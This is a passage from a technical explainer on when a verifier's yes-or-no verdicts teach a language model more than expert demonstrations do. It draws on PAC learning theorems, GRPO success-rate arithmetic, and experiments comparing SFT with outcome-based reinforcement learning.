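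| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 900 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The verdict gives more information than a demonstration once more than half of the possible answers are correct. Correct proofs make up far less than half of all possible texts. But a learner that guesses better than at random can use its own chance of success as $p$, so a model that succeeds on half of its attempts gets a full bit from each verdict.

A training signal is useful to the extent that it helps with new questions, regardless of how many bits it contains. A 400-token solution written with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can contain up to about 6,200 bits, but many of these only determine the wording. A verifier's verdict can therefore help more with new questions than any number of demonstrations.

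### Three kinds of feedback

Hanneke and colleagues compare the signals in a common set-up. The learner knows a reward class that includes the true rule, as in the theory of Joshi and colleagues, but the class may be infinite. Each rule accepts at least one and at most $\ell$ answers to a question. The training questions are independent random draws, and for each of them the learner gets one of these kinds of feedback:

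- **Full set:** the learner sees all the correct answers.
- **Verdict:** the learner proposes one answer and finds out whether it is correct. The technical name is bandit feedback.
- **Demonstration:** the learner sees one correct answer, and the demonstrator may choose it in any way, for example by always avoiding certain methods.

After training, the learner gives one answer to each new question. A reward class is learnable from a kind of feedback if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, some finite number of examples brings the error down to $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This must hold for every true rule, every distribution of questions and every demonstrator. This kind of guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

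Hardly any real task comes with the full set of correct answers, since nobody can list all the proofs of a theorem. The full set gives an upper limit on what verdicts or demonstrations can teach, because a learner that sees it can work out the verdict on any answer and pick out a demonstration. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if the number of possible answers is finite, verdicts suffice for learning exactly the same reward classes as full sets, while demonstrations suffice for fewer.

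### One verdict against any number of demonstrations

Their example has infinitely many questions and three possible answers. It is like an exam where a student can use method 1, 2 or 3 on every question. Method 1 is running a computer program, and the other two are handwritten. The student doesn't know whether the examiner allows programs. An examiner who allows them accepts method 1 on every question, along with one of the handwritten methods, which varies from question to question without any pattern. An examiner who forbids programs accepts both handwritten methods on every question.

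One verdict is enough for the student to choose the right method. The student tries method 1 on any question, keeps using it if the examiner accepts it, and otherwise switches to method 2. Either way, the student makes no mistakes after that.

Now suppose the student instead reads model solutions by someone who always writes by hand.

| Question | Demonstration | Correct if programs are allowed | Correct if programs are forbidden |
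|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| D (new) | none | 1, and either 2 or 3 | 2 and 3 |

The demonstrations fit both kinds of examiner equally well, and a million more would too. To see the effect on question D, suppose the examiner forbids programs with probability 1/3, and a coin toss decides which handwritten method a permissive examiner accepts. Method 1 is then wrong with probability 1/3. Method 2 is wrong if the examiner allows programs and the coin picks method 3, which has probability $\frac23\cdot\frac12=\frac13$. Method 3 is wrong with the same probability, so the student can do no better than choose at random.

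With $n$ equally likely questions and $m$ demonstrations, the average error is therefore at least

$$\frac13\left(1-\frac1n\right)^m.$$

For a million questions and 1,000 demonstrations, that is 33.3%. No fixed number of demonstrations is enough, because $n$ can be arbitrarily large.

Each demonstration here provides one bit of information, since methods 2 and 3 are equally likely, while the verdict on method 1 provides only 0.92 bits. But the verdict's information applies to all the questions, whereas a demonstration's is limited to one.

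The example depends on a demonstrator who never uses method 1. If the demonstrator chose evenly among the correct methods, a permissive examiner's model solutions would use a program about half the time, and the chance of seeing ten in a row without one would be 1 in 1,024. A student who saw ten such solutions could safely conclude that the examiner forbids programs. Real experts fall between these two cases. They use several methods but avoid some correct ones out of taste or habit, so a reader of their solutions can't tell whether a missing method is wrong or just unfashionable.

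### Why overlaps matter

The safe answer is one that every remaining rule accepts, as with the hedging learner of Joshi and colleagues, so learning from demonstrations depends on the overlaps between rules. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a reward class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the overlaps of up to $\ell+1$ of its rules are learnable from full sets. They developed this part of their work with the help of Claude and ChatGPT.

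One direction has a short proof. Suppose a demonstrator shows only answers that several rules all accept. These demonstrations are valid under each rule, so a learner that always succeeds must end up nearly always right under every rule, which means it must nearly always answer inside the overlap. In the exam example, the overlap between "programs are forbidden" and one version of "programs are allowed" is a single handwritten method for each question, either 2 or 3, with no pattern. No learner can work out an arbitrary list of 2s and 3s for infinitely many questions by seeing some of them.

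If a collection of rules has no answer in common on a question, then some group of at most $\ell+1$ of those rules also has none in common. To see why, pick one rule, which accepts at most $\ell$ answers. For each of those answers, pick another rule in the collection that rejects it. Together, these are at most $\ell+1$ rules with no answer in common, so checking larger groups can't reveal a new kind of conflict. With $\ell=2$, the sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} show that three rules may be necessary, since any two of these sets share an answer but all three do not.

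For the other direction, Hanneke and colleagues construct a learner. It keeps a collection of rules that fit the demonstrations, after a further check that removes rules likely to conflict with the others on new questions. It then chooses its answers, with some randomness, so that it does fairly well under every rule it has kept. This compromise is what makes demonstrations expensive. Suppose that for some weighting of the remaining rules, every answer to a question is wrong with probability at least $\nu$. Draw $\ell+1$ rules at random with those weights. The first rule accepts at most $\ell$ answers, and each of the other rules has a chance of at least $\nu$ to reject the particular answer assigned to it. So the drawn rules have no answer in common with probability at least

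$$\nu^{\ell}.$$

With $\nu=0.01$ and $\ell=2$, this can be as small as 1 in 10,000, so a 1% chance of error may show up only as very rare conflicts among rules. The learner needs on the order of 10,000 demonstrations to make conflicts that rare.

### How many examples each signal needs

The guarantees below omit constants, logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the reward class. Here $k$ is the number of possible answers to a question, correct or not. The row for demonstrations applies to the hardest reward classes learnable from demonstrations.

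| Feedback | Order of growth | $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\ell=2$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\ell=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sets | $1/\varepsilon$ | 100 | 100 |
| Verdicts | $k/\varepsilon$ | $100k$ | $100k$ |
| Demonstrations | $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

With three possible answers, the figure for verdicts is 300, far below the figure for demonstrations. The two are equal at $k=100$ for $\ell=2$ and at $k=10{,}000$ for $\ell=3$. These figures only indicate orders of magnitude. The explicit lower bound that Hanneke and colleagues prove is much smaller than $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\ell=2$, $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$ is a million, but the bound is only 244 demonstrations for the basic version of their hardest class.

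That class is easiest to picture for $\ell=2$. For example, 2,500 questions could fill a grid of 50 columns and 50 rows, with 1 and 2 as the possible answers. A coin toss for each question picks a designated answer, which is always correct and which the demonstrator always shows. The other answer is also correct, except in one secret column if it is 1 or in one secret row if it is 2.

Demonstrations reveal the designated answers but nothing about the secret column or row. On a question the learner hasn't seen, its guess differs from the designated answer half the time, and a guess that differs has a 1 in 50 chance of being wrong, so the error rate on unseen questions is 1%. To get the overall error rate down to 0.04%, the learner has to see 96% of the grid, which takes about 8,000 random demonstrations.

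With verdicts, the learner can propose answer 1 every time. The verifier rejects it about once in 100 tries, and the rejection reveals the secret column. The learner then answers 1 outside that column and 2 inside it. It can still be wrong only on the question where the secret row crosses the column, so its error is at most 1 in 2,500, or 0.04%. In the three-dimensional version, with $\ell=3$ and 125,000 questions, reaching the same error takes about 400,000 demonstrations but still only about 100 verdicts.

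Other reward classes with the same $\ell$ are far easier to learn from demonstrations. Hanneke and colleagues give an example where every answer to one question is correct and every other question has a single correct answer. Learning it takes only on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, so a large number of correct answers does not by itself make many demonstrations necessary.

### The cost of having to guess

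The factor $k$ matters more than anything else in the table. In the general method of Hanneke and colleagues, the learner proposes a random answer to each training question and later uses the verdicts to remove candidate answering patterns. A wrong candidate can be removed only when the random answer matches the candidate's answer, which happens with probability $1/k$.

This is an upper bound for one method, but a factor of this size is unavoidable for some tasks. Suppose 2% of questions are the same hard question, which has one correct answer among $k$ candidates, and the learner already knows the answers to all the others. To get its error below 1%, it must find that answer. The question comes up about once in 50 draws, and finding the answer takes about $k/2$ guesses, so a learner that is only told yes or no needs about $25k$ draws. With $k=1{,}000$, that is 25,000 draws, while a learner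 with demonstrations needs about 50 because it only has to see the question once.

At an error of 1%, $k/\varepsilon$ is 400 for a multiple-choice test with four options, 100,000 for a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and about $10^{472}$ for texts of 100 tokens. Verdicts on random texts or programs are therefore worthless in practice, because nearly all of them are "no", and each "no" rules out only one of an astronomical number of texts.

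A verifier's verdicts become useful when the learner already guesses well. A model that succeeds 5% of the time needs 20 attempts on average to find a correct answer, no matter how many texts are possible. That average is the inverse of the model's success rate, which depends on its earlier training and doesn't appear in these theorems.

### Why the two theories agree

For finite reward classes, Joshi and colleagues prove a guarantee that needs on the order of $\log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon$ correct demonstrations. This is consistent with the $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$ bound and the exam example because both involve infinite reward classes.

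Limiting the exam to $n$ questions makes the class finite. There are $2^n$ versions of "programs are allowed" and one of "programs are forbidden", so $\log_2|\mathcal R|$ is about $n$. The guarantee is then useful only when $m$ is well above $n$, and by then the learner has seen most of the questions. The 50-by-50 grid has at most $2{,}500\cdot 2^{2500}$ rules, a number whose base-2 logarithm is about 2,511. For an error of 0.04%, $\log_2|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon$ is over six million, although 8,000 demonstrations are enough.

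If $\ell$ is at least 2, then for any fixed finite class, $\log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$ once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. This doesn't happen for Hanneke and colleagues' hardest class, because it contains grids of every size, so there is a larger grid for each smaller $\varepsilon$.

If the list of rules is finite and fairly short, demonstrations can again be the better signal. With a million rules, the weight-update learner of Joshi and colleagues makes at most 19 mistakes, whatever $k$ is. A learner told only whether its answer is correct can pick one accepted answer for each rule, give the most common pick, and, if that is wrong, discard every rule it was picked for. The most common of $k$ answers is the pick for at least $1/k$ of the remaining rules, so each mistake removes at least that share. This limits the learner to 34 mistakes when $k=3$,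 but the limit rises to about 13,800 when $k=1{,}000$.

### When no rule fits exactly

All of this assumes that one of the rules is true. Pour and colleagues also study the case where every rule is sometimes wrong. Their learner answers a sequence of questions and gets one of three kinds of feedback after each answer. With mistake-unknown feedback, it sees one correct answer. With mistake-known feedback, it also finds out whether its own answer was correct. With set-valued feedback, it sees all the correct answers.

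Regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number of rounds in which the best single rule misdescribes the set of correct answers. In the three-rule example described earlier, regret was 100 after 900 rounds. More generally, when the mistake is unknown, regret in this example is at least $T/9$ after $T$ rounds.

One extra bit per round, telling the learner whether its own answer was correct, changes this. In that example, the learner would notice within a few dozen rounds that answer 3 fails about twice as often as the others. It would stop answering 3 and finish the 900 rounds with little more than 300 mistakes. In the exam example, which is impossible without the extra bit, the learner would make at most one mistake.

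For mistake-known feedback in general, Pour and colleagues prove that some learner keeps its regret to order

$$\sqrt{D\,k\,T\log T},$$

where $D$ is the number of mistakes that the best learner can be forced to make when one of the rules is true. With $D=1$, $k=3$ and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, this is about 6,400 mistakes, or 0.6% of the rounds. The $T/9$ bound for the mistake-unknown case gives at least 111,000. With the full set of correct answers, the regret in the three-rule example never exceeds $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, however long the sequence.

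The number of possible answers, $k$, appears in this formula too, so the guarantee is uninformative until $T$ is larger than $k$, which never happens for written proofs.

Pour and colleagues exclude learners that receive only a yes or no. They consider this signal too weak for their setting because an adversary can keep repeating a question, and the learner may get it wrong until it has tried every wrong answer. If only one of 1,000 answers is correct, that can mean 999 mistakes on one question. A learner that also sees a demonstration can repeat it the next time the question appears. Ordinary outcome-based training provides only the yes or no, while their mistake-known feedback is closer to a set of expert solutions combined with a verifier.

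### How far this carries over to trained networks

The theorems predict very little about how many examples a real model needs. If a problem has 1,000 correct texts, a low estimate, then $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$ at an error of 1% is $10^{2000}$, and language models learn from far fewer demonstrations. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) reports a pilot in which 1,200 demonstrations brought a model to 78.5% on the hard part of a benchmark, while 15 steps of GRPO left it at about 31%, where it had started.

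Real tasks must therefore be much easier than the worst case. Correct answers to related questions usually have a lot in common, unlike the coin tosses in the grid, and demonstrators rarely choose their answers to hide the fact the learner needs. A pretrained model also starts with a strong prior over which answers are plausible. Pour and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover such prior knowledge, the amount of computation needed, or grades finer than right or wrong. Hanneke and colleagues also allow their learners unlimited computation.

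The learners in the theorems also use verdicts much better than GRPO does. They keep track of every rule that might be true and can propose any answer, while GRPO gets verdicts only on answers the model samples. On the exam, a model fine-tuned on handwritten solutions would almost never propose running a program, so it would be unlikely ever to get the verdict on that approach, which is needed to settle the question.

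## When does a model succeed often enough to learn from a verifier?

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if it fails every attempt. The success rate it needs depends on how many attempts the developer can run, and its actual success rate depends on how many different answers count as correct.

### The chance of a useful group

Suppose the model's success rate on a question is $p$, and GRPO samples a group of $G$ independent rollouts. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The group therefore contains both successes and failures with probability

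$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

When the verifier only accepts or rejects, these mixed groups are the only ones that teach the model anything, because equal rewards make every advantage zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how large the update from a mixed group is. If $c$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, the update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{c\,(G-c)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),$$

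where $\bar s_+$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the correct rollouts and $\bar s_-$ is the average over the wrong ones. In a group of eight, the factor in front is 0 with no successes, 0.33 with one and 0.5 with four. The first success therefore adds more than the next three together. The formula leaves out the KL penalty, which can still pull the model toward the reference policy when a group is silent, meaning that all its rewards are equal.

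| Success rate | Mixed groups with $G=8$ | Mixed groups with $G=64$ | Average rollouts until both outcomes appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6% | 12% | 500 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 100 |
| 5% | 34% | 96% | 20 |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% | 3 |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% | 10 |

The last column uses a formula from *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) for the average number of rollouts needed to get at least one success and one failure. If the first rollout succeeds, a failure takes $1/(1-p)$ more rollouts on average, and if it fails, a success takes $1/p$ more. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities and adding the first rollout gives $1/p+1/(1-p)-1$. For hard problems, this is almost exactly $1/p$.

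With eight rollouts, most groups are silent when the model's success rate on a problem is below about 8.3% or above about 91.7%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts each. For that model, 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would be silent. It failed all 64 attempts on only 4% of the problems and solved another 7% every time.

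Li and colleagues measured the same waste during training, with eight rollouts for each of 256 problems per step. Early on, the share of problems with no correct rollout reached about 95%. The share of rollouts that contributed to an update peaked below 60% and had fallen to about 20% after 1,000 steps, partly because the model by then solved many problems in all eight rollouts.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong groups and relative performance across training checkpoints. But a model that is weak for any reason will also produce more all-wrong groups, so the correlation can't show how much of the weakness those groups caused.

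### Fifty solutions instead of one

The success rate is a sum over the answer set:

$$p=\sum_{y\in\sigma(x)}\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

If a question has one correct answer and the model gives it probability 0.002, only 1.6% of groups of eight samples are mixed, meaning they contain both correct and incorrect answers. If there are fifty correct answers with probability 0.002 each, then $p=0.1$ and 57% of groups are mixed. Mixed groups, which are the useful ones for learning, are about 36 times as common, although the model is no more likely to find any particular answer. Training also doesn't require choosing in advance which of the fifty answers the model should learn.

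The effect is far larger for written solutions. If a model gives each token of a 400-token proof a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about $5\times10^{-19}$, so a verifier that accepted only this exact wording would practically never accept a sample. A model that solves the problem 10% of the time must spread that 10% over an enormous number of acceptable texts, about $2\times10^{17}$ if each is as improbable as this one.

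Having many correct answers does not help if the starting model gives them almost no total probability. If there are $10^{100}$ correct proofs and the model writes each with probability $10^{-110}$, its success rate is $10^{-10}$, and only about one in 1.25 billion groups of eight samples contains a correct proof. A model that never learned Lean's syntax has this problem because it almost never writes a proof that Lean accepts.

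### How much probability theory requires

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study a related question for Best-of-N sampling, where the model writes $N$ answers and the verifier picks out a correct one if there is one. They compare the model $\hat\pi$ with some good policy $\pi$ for the task and define

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

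$\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the probability that an answer drawn from the good policy is at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under that policy, so lower is better. With a number of samples proportional to $N$, Best-of-N provably falls short of the good policy by an amount of order $\mathrm{Cov}_N$.

The model itself can serve as the good policy, without a human expert, once its wrong answers are removed and its correct ones are scaled up to a total probability of one. Each correct answer then becomes $1/p$ times as likely as before, where $p$ is the model's original success rate on the question, so $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of questions with a success rate of at most $1/N$, including those the model never solves. With $N=100$, this is the share it solves at most 1% of the time. $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the same whether a success rate comes from one likely answer or from a billion unlikely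 ones.

The SFT loss does not reliably indicate coverage. In one experiment on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data kept falling during training while coverage got worse. The KL divergence can also be large when coverage is good. Suppose a demonstrator proves the odd-number theorem by last digits 1% of the time. Fifty demonstrations will include no such proof with probability 61%, and a learner that matches them exactly will then give that proof zero probability. The KL divergence is infinite, even though the learner is missing only 1% of the demonstrator's answers.

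*The Coverage Principle* proves its result for Best-of-N and calls the corresponding requirement for GRPO less well understood. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove one for simple relatives of GRPO, in a model where only the last layer learns and every question has a single correct text. If the starting model gives that text probability $\alpha$, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of verdicts of order

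$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\right),$$

up to logarithms, where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the model's features separate correct tokens from wrong ones. At an error of 1%, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raises the sum in brackets from 110 to 600. At $\alpha=10^{-6}$ it is about a million.

If the starting model does no better than random guessing on a question, $1/\alpha$ grows exponentially with the length of the answer. In the worst case, no method that uses only final verdicts can avoid this. Outcome-based training may therefore need exponentially many verdicts to get below the error that supervised training already reached. A verifier that checks every partial answer removes this exponential growth. With ten possible tokens and twenty positions, random guessing takes on the order of $10^{20}$ attempts if the verifier checks only the whole answer, but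 only about 200 if it checks each token.

When many texts are correct, the success rate $p$ would presumably replace $\alpha$, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. The lower bound also comes from the worst possible set of questions, where skill at one doesn't help with another.

### Training from near zero

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied the starting probability of the correct answer. The only correct answer was one exact film quotation, so its probability was easy to measure. In some runs they first used SFT to make the quotation more likely.

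| Starting model | Before outcome-based training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B after SFT | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT | 42.8% | 100% |

Model size can't explain the pattern, because the largest model failed completely without SFT and the smallest succeeded with it.

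These numbers don't give a general threshold. On one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model started at 3.9%, slightly above the level that had sufficed for the quotation, and reached only 10%. After SFT on the correct answer, it started at 27% and reached 86%. The original model went from 3.9% to 92% when a second language model gave partial credit for each of five intermediate results. But that reward was designed for this one problem, and it didn't work on a model that the researchers had trained to avoid the answer.

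Practice on some questions can also raise a model's success rate on others. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small model to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its branches. With ten branches of ten nodes, the model never succeeded, and its success rate stayed at zero under a variant of GRPO and three methods meant to help when rewards are rare. All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model's success rate started at about 20%.

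Adding an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes to the training data solved the problem, and the model reached about 85% on the large graphs with no change to the algorithm. Adding easier graphs with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which fails when there are ten.

A model with a measured success rate of zero may still have a small positive one. *POPE* (2026) calls a problem hard if pass@k is close to zero, with $k$ up to 128. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and one that succeeds 2.3% of the time still has a 5% chance. A long enough run will find some of these rare successes.

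*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it had never solved in the measured attempts before training. The model first received credit for each unit test passed, then only for programs that passed every test. After that switch, it solved fewer than 1% of the tasks for about 450 steps but eventually solved nearly all of them, so the method would have looked like a failure if training had stopped after 400 steps.

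### What an improvement costs

A long solution needs many correct steps in a row, so small gains in skill can matter a lot at the start. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, analyse a learner that makes $T$ independent decisions and gets a reward only if all of them are right. If each decision is right with probability $P$, the success rate is $P^T$. With twelve decisions, $P=0.5$ gives a success rate of 0.02%, and $P=0.8$ gives 6.9%. In groups of eight attempts, the share with both successes and failures rises from 0.2% to 43%.

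SFT gives feedback on every decision, so it can raise $P$ before the first full success. In the model of Patel and colleagues, SFT shortens the initial period in which outcome-based training makes almost no progress. They saw the same effect in a real one-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. Its reward stayed near zero at first without SFT, and rose sooner with more SFT.

They also calculated the best use of a fixed amount of computation. In their example, 30% of the SFT labels are wrong and the verifier is perfect. SFT alone does better than outcome-based training alone when computation is scarce, but worse when it is plentiful, because outcome-based training avoids the bad labels. Combining the two is best at every amount of computation. With perfect labels, SFT is the better use of computation. The calculation leaves out the expense of obtaining demonstrations, which favours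 SFT wherever experts have to write them.

Developers can also vary the number of rollouts according to each problem's difficulty. Li and colleagues estimated each problem's success rate from the previous pass over the data and moved rollouts from easy problems to hard ones, each of which could get up to 93. Average scores rose by 2 to 4 points with the same total number of rollouts. Giving every problem the same number of rollouts would have taken about twice the computation to achieve the same result.

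Another approach is to keep sampling until a correct answer appears. This can triple the computation on average, according to *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026), which adds 128 demonstrations instead. A larger model may succeed more often, but each of its tokens takes more computation, so the same compute budget allows fewer rollouts and updates (*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, 2026).

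### When demonstrations leave little to learn

Sagtani and Garg, whose pilot strongly favoured demonstrations, then measured what GRPO adds after SFT. They generated 1,877 tasks in which a model must use a GPU training run's settings, performance summaries and log extracts to find out why the run failed. The model must name the fault, give quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A program recomputes the right values and gives partial credit for each part.

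The model had 3 billion parameters. SFT made two passes over 1,200 perfect answers, and GRPO ran for 60 steps, each with sixteen tasks and eight rollouts per task. The scores are average credit, from 0 to 1.

| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks with new wording and variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

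In this study, which cost $8.69 in computation, 2,400 passes over a demonstration raised the score on the hard tasks by 51.9 points out of 100. GRPO, with 7,680 rollouts, raised it by 1.6 points without SFT and by about 0.2 points after SFT. The main planned comparison covered the hard tasks that involve calculations or interacting faults. On these, adding GRPO after SFT raised the score by 0.22 points (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51). On the corresponding tasks with new wording, it raised the score by 0.33 points (0.02 to 0.68).

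Sagtani and Garg suggest that SFT left mostly systematic errors, from which GRPO can learn little. Suppose an answer has four parts and every rollout gets the same three right. Each reward is then 0.75 and every advantage is zero, so the group provides no learning signal even though no rollout failed completely. Of the 160 hard tasks that the model didn't fully solve after SFT, 95 received the same score on all three test rollouts.

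They present this as a hypothesis, and three rollouts are weak evidence for it. If one rollout in ten scored differently from the rest, three rollouts would still all get the same score 73% of the time, but a training group of eight would do so only 43% of the time. Some of those 95 tasks therefore probably produced useful groups.

GRPO without SFT may have done poorly because the run was too short. All-zero rewards don't explain the result, because the untrained model already earned about 0.31 in partial credit. In Li and colleagues' experiment, most groups failed completely for about the first 70 steps, even with sixteen times as many problems per step. Sagtani and Garg also chose a low learning rate and trained each version only once, and they limit their conclusion to this scale.

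The tasks also favour imitation. The program that generated them supplied the demonstrations, so the demonstrations contained no mistakes, and each task has one set of correct values. Learning to copy the demonstrations is therefore nearly the same as learning to answer correctly. This makes the 51.9-point gain a poor guide to what SFT would achieve on proofs and programs, which can be correct in many ways.

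## Why can practice against a verifier beat studying expert solutions?

In Sagtani and Garg's experiment, perfect demonstrations left GRPO almost nothing to improve. But *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers used reinforcement learning to train strong reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. No general theory explains when a verifier's yes-or-no verdict is enough, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, lists the question as unsolved. Researchers have instead proposed specific ways expert solutions can fall short, each under its own assumptions.

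### Experts leave out their dead ends

A published proof seldom includes the attempts that failed. A model that learns only from such proofs gets no practice at abandoning a failed approach and returning to an earlier point. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) studies this problem by treating reasoning as a search for a path through a graph.

The path starts at a source and reaches a fork with $W$ branches. Each branch is a chain of $K$ steps ending in a leaf, and one of the leaves is the target. Each step has $L$ parallel edges, which represent equally good ways to carry it out, and a single edge connects each step to the next. The model chooses each move based only on its previous move. Before post-training, it picks at random among all the edges at its current position, including the one it just used.

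The demonstrations are shortest paths, so they contain only forward moves. SFT on them therefore makes the model keep going forward after any forward move, but doesn't change what it does after a backward move.

Suppose $L=5$ and the model has reached the wrong leaf. To back up one step, it must first take one of five edges back instead of the connecting edge forward, which has probability 5/6, and then take the connecting edge back instead of one of five edges forward, which has probability 1/6. If it goes forward at either point, it returns all the way to the leaf. With three steps in the branch, its chance of getting out in one try is $(5/36)^3$, or about 1 in 373.

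Outcome-based training trains the model on its own paths. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for each move, so long detours into wrong branches lower it. Wei and Kim prove that the model learns to keep going forward after a forward move and backward after a backward move. Early in training, some updates in the middle of a branch push the model in the wrong direction, because a backward move there may follow either a dead end or a pointless turn. These wrong updates stop once the forward moves are reliable.

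They give the search time as order $W\cdot L^K$ after SFT and $W\cdot K$ after outcome-based training. For $W=K=3$ and $L=5$, these are 375 and 9, up to constants. The constants are large, and the average number of moves follows from the probabilities that each model learns:

| Model ($W=K=3$, $L=5$) | Average moves to reach the target |
|---|---|
| Before post-training | 438 |
| SFT on shortest paths | about 3,180 |
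| Outcome-based training | 36 |
| SFT on the outcome-trained model's paths | 36 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on perfect solutions makes this search about seven times slower than no post-training. A random walk can drift out of a wrong branch, but the SFT model goes all the way back to the leaf whenever it turns forward. When each branch has a fourth step, the SFT model needs about 22,900 moves, compared with 46 for the outcome-trained model.

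The last row of the table shows that SFT can also teach a model to search well, given suitable examples. The outcome-trained model's paths include dead ends and the way back from them, and a model that imitates those paths searches just as well. A human expert who wrote out failed attempts could presumably teach the same skill. Adding a program that stops the SFT model from repeating a move also greatly reduces its search time, to order $W\cdot K\cdot L$, or 45 against 9 in the example.

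The result is about speed, since every path in this graph reaches the target eventually. The verdict is therefore always 1, and the model learns only from the length penalty. The model also does not use the target specified in the question. If it could, SFT might teach it to take the right branch at the fork, so it would not need to go back.

Even without that information, a developer who can check answers could restart the SFT model after every eighth move. The model picks the right branch a third of the time and then arrives in eight moves, so this takes 24 moves on average, compared with 36 for backtracking. Restarts work badly when a solution needs many correct choices in a row. With ten forks of three branches each, random restarts take $3^{10}=59{,}049$ attempts on average. A model that backs up from each wrong turn before reaching the next fork needs about 30 choices.

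Swamy and colleagues doubt that recovery from mistakes explains much of the advantage of practice for language models, because a model can't delete a token it has written. This objection is strong when the verifier checks every line, as a proof checker does. It is weaker when the model reasons at length before answering, because the model can write that an approach has failed and then try another.

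### Checking can be simpler than producing

Swamy and colleagues prefer a different explanation, which they developed for preference data. Such data consist of pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. A developer can train the policy directly to make the better answers more probable, or train a reward model to score each answer and let the policy practise against those scores.

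Practice against a reward model usually works better. This is puzzling because the reward model learned from the same pairs, so its scores can't add information about people's preferences.

Under ideal conditions, the two methods give exactly the same result. A standard assumption is that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Direct training uses $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ as the score. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that fits the pairs best. If the reward model can represent exactly the same scores as the policy, its best fit is $\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$. The policy then practises against this score, with a bonus for entropy, which measures how varied its answers are. It maximizes

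$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\text{Entropy}(\pi)=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $\pi=\hat\pi$, so practice leads to the same policy as direct training.

Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize online posts either directly on preference pairs or through practice, using the same pairs, starting model and loss function for both methods. During practice, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones. Practice raised the win rate by about 10 to 12 percentage points over direct training, whether the dataset was large or small.

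They attribute this to a generation–verification gap: a rule for judging answers can be much simpler than a policy for producing them. In a maze, for example, the rule is to reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy must specify a direction at every position. If simple rules take less data to learn, the reward model can learn a good one from the available pairs. Policy training then has to search only the behaviours that are optimal for some simple rule, a much smaller set than all behaviours. The learner of Joshi and colleagues relies on the same kind of simplicity but uses no verifier.

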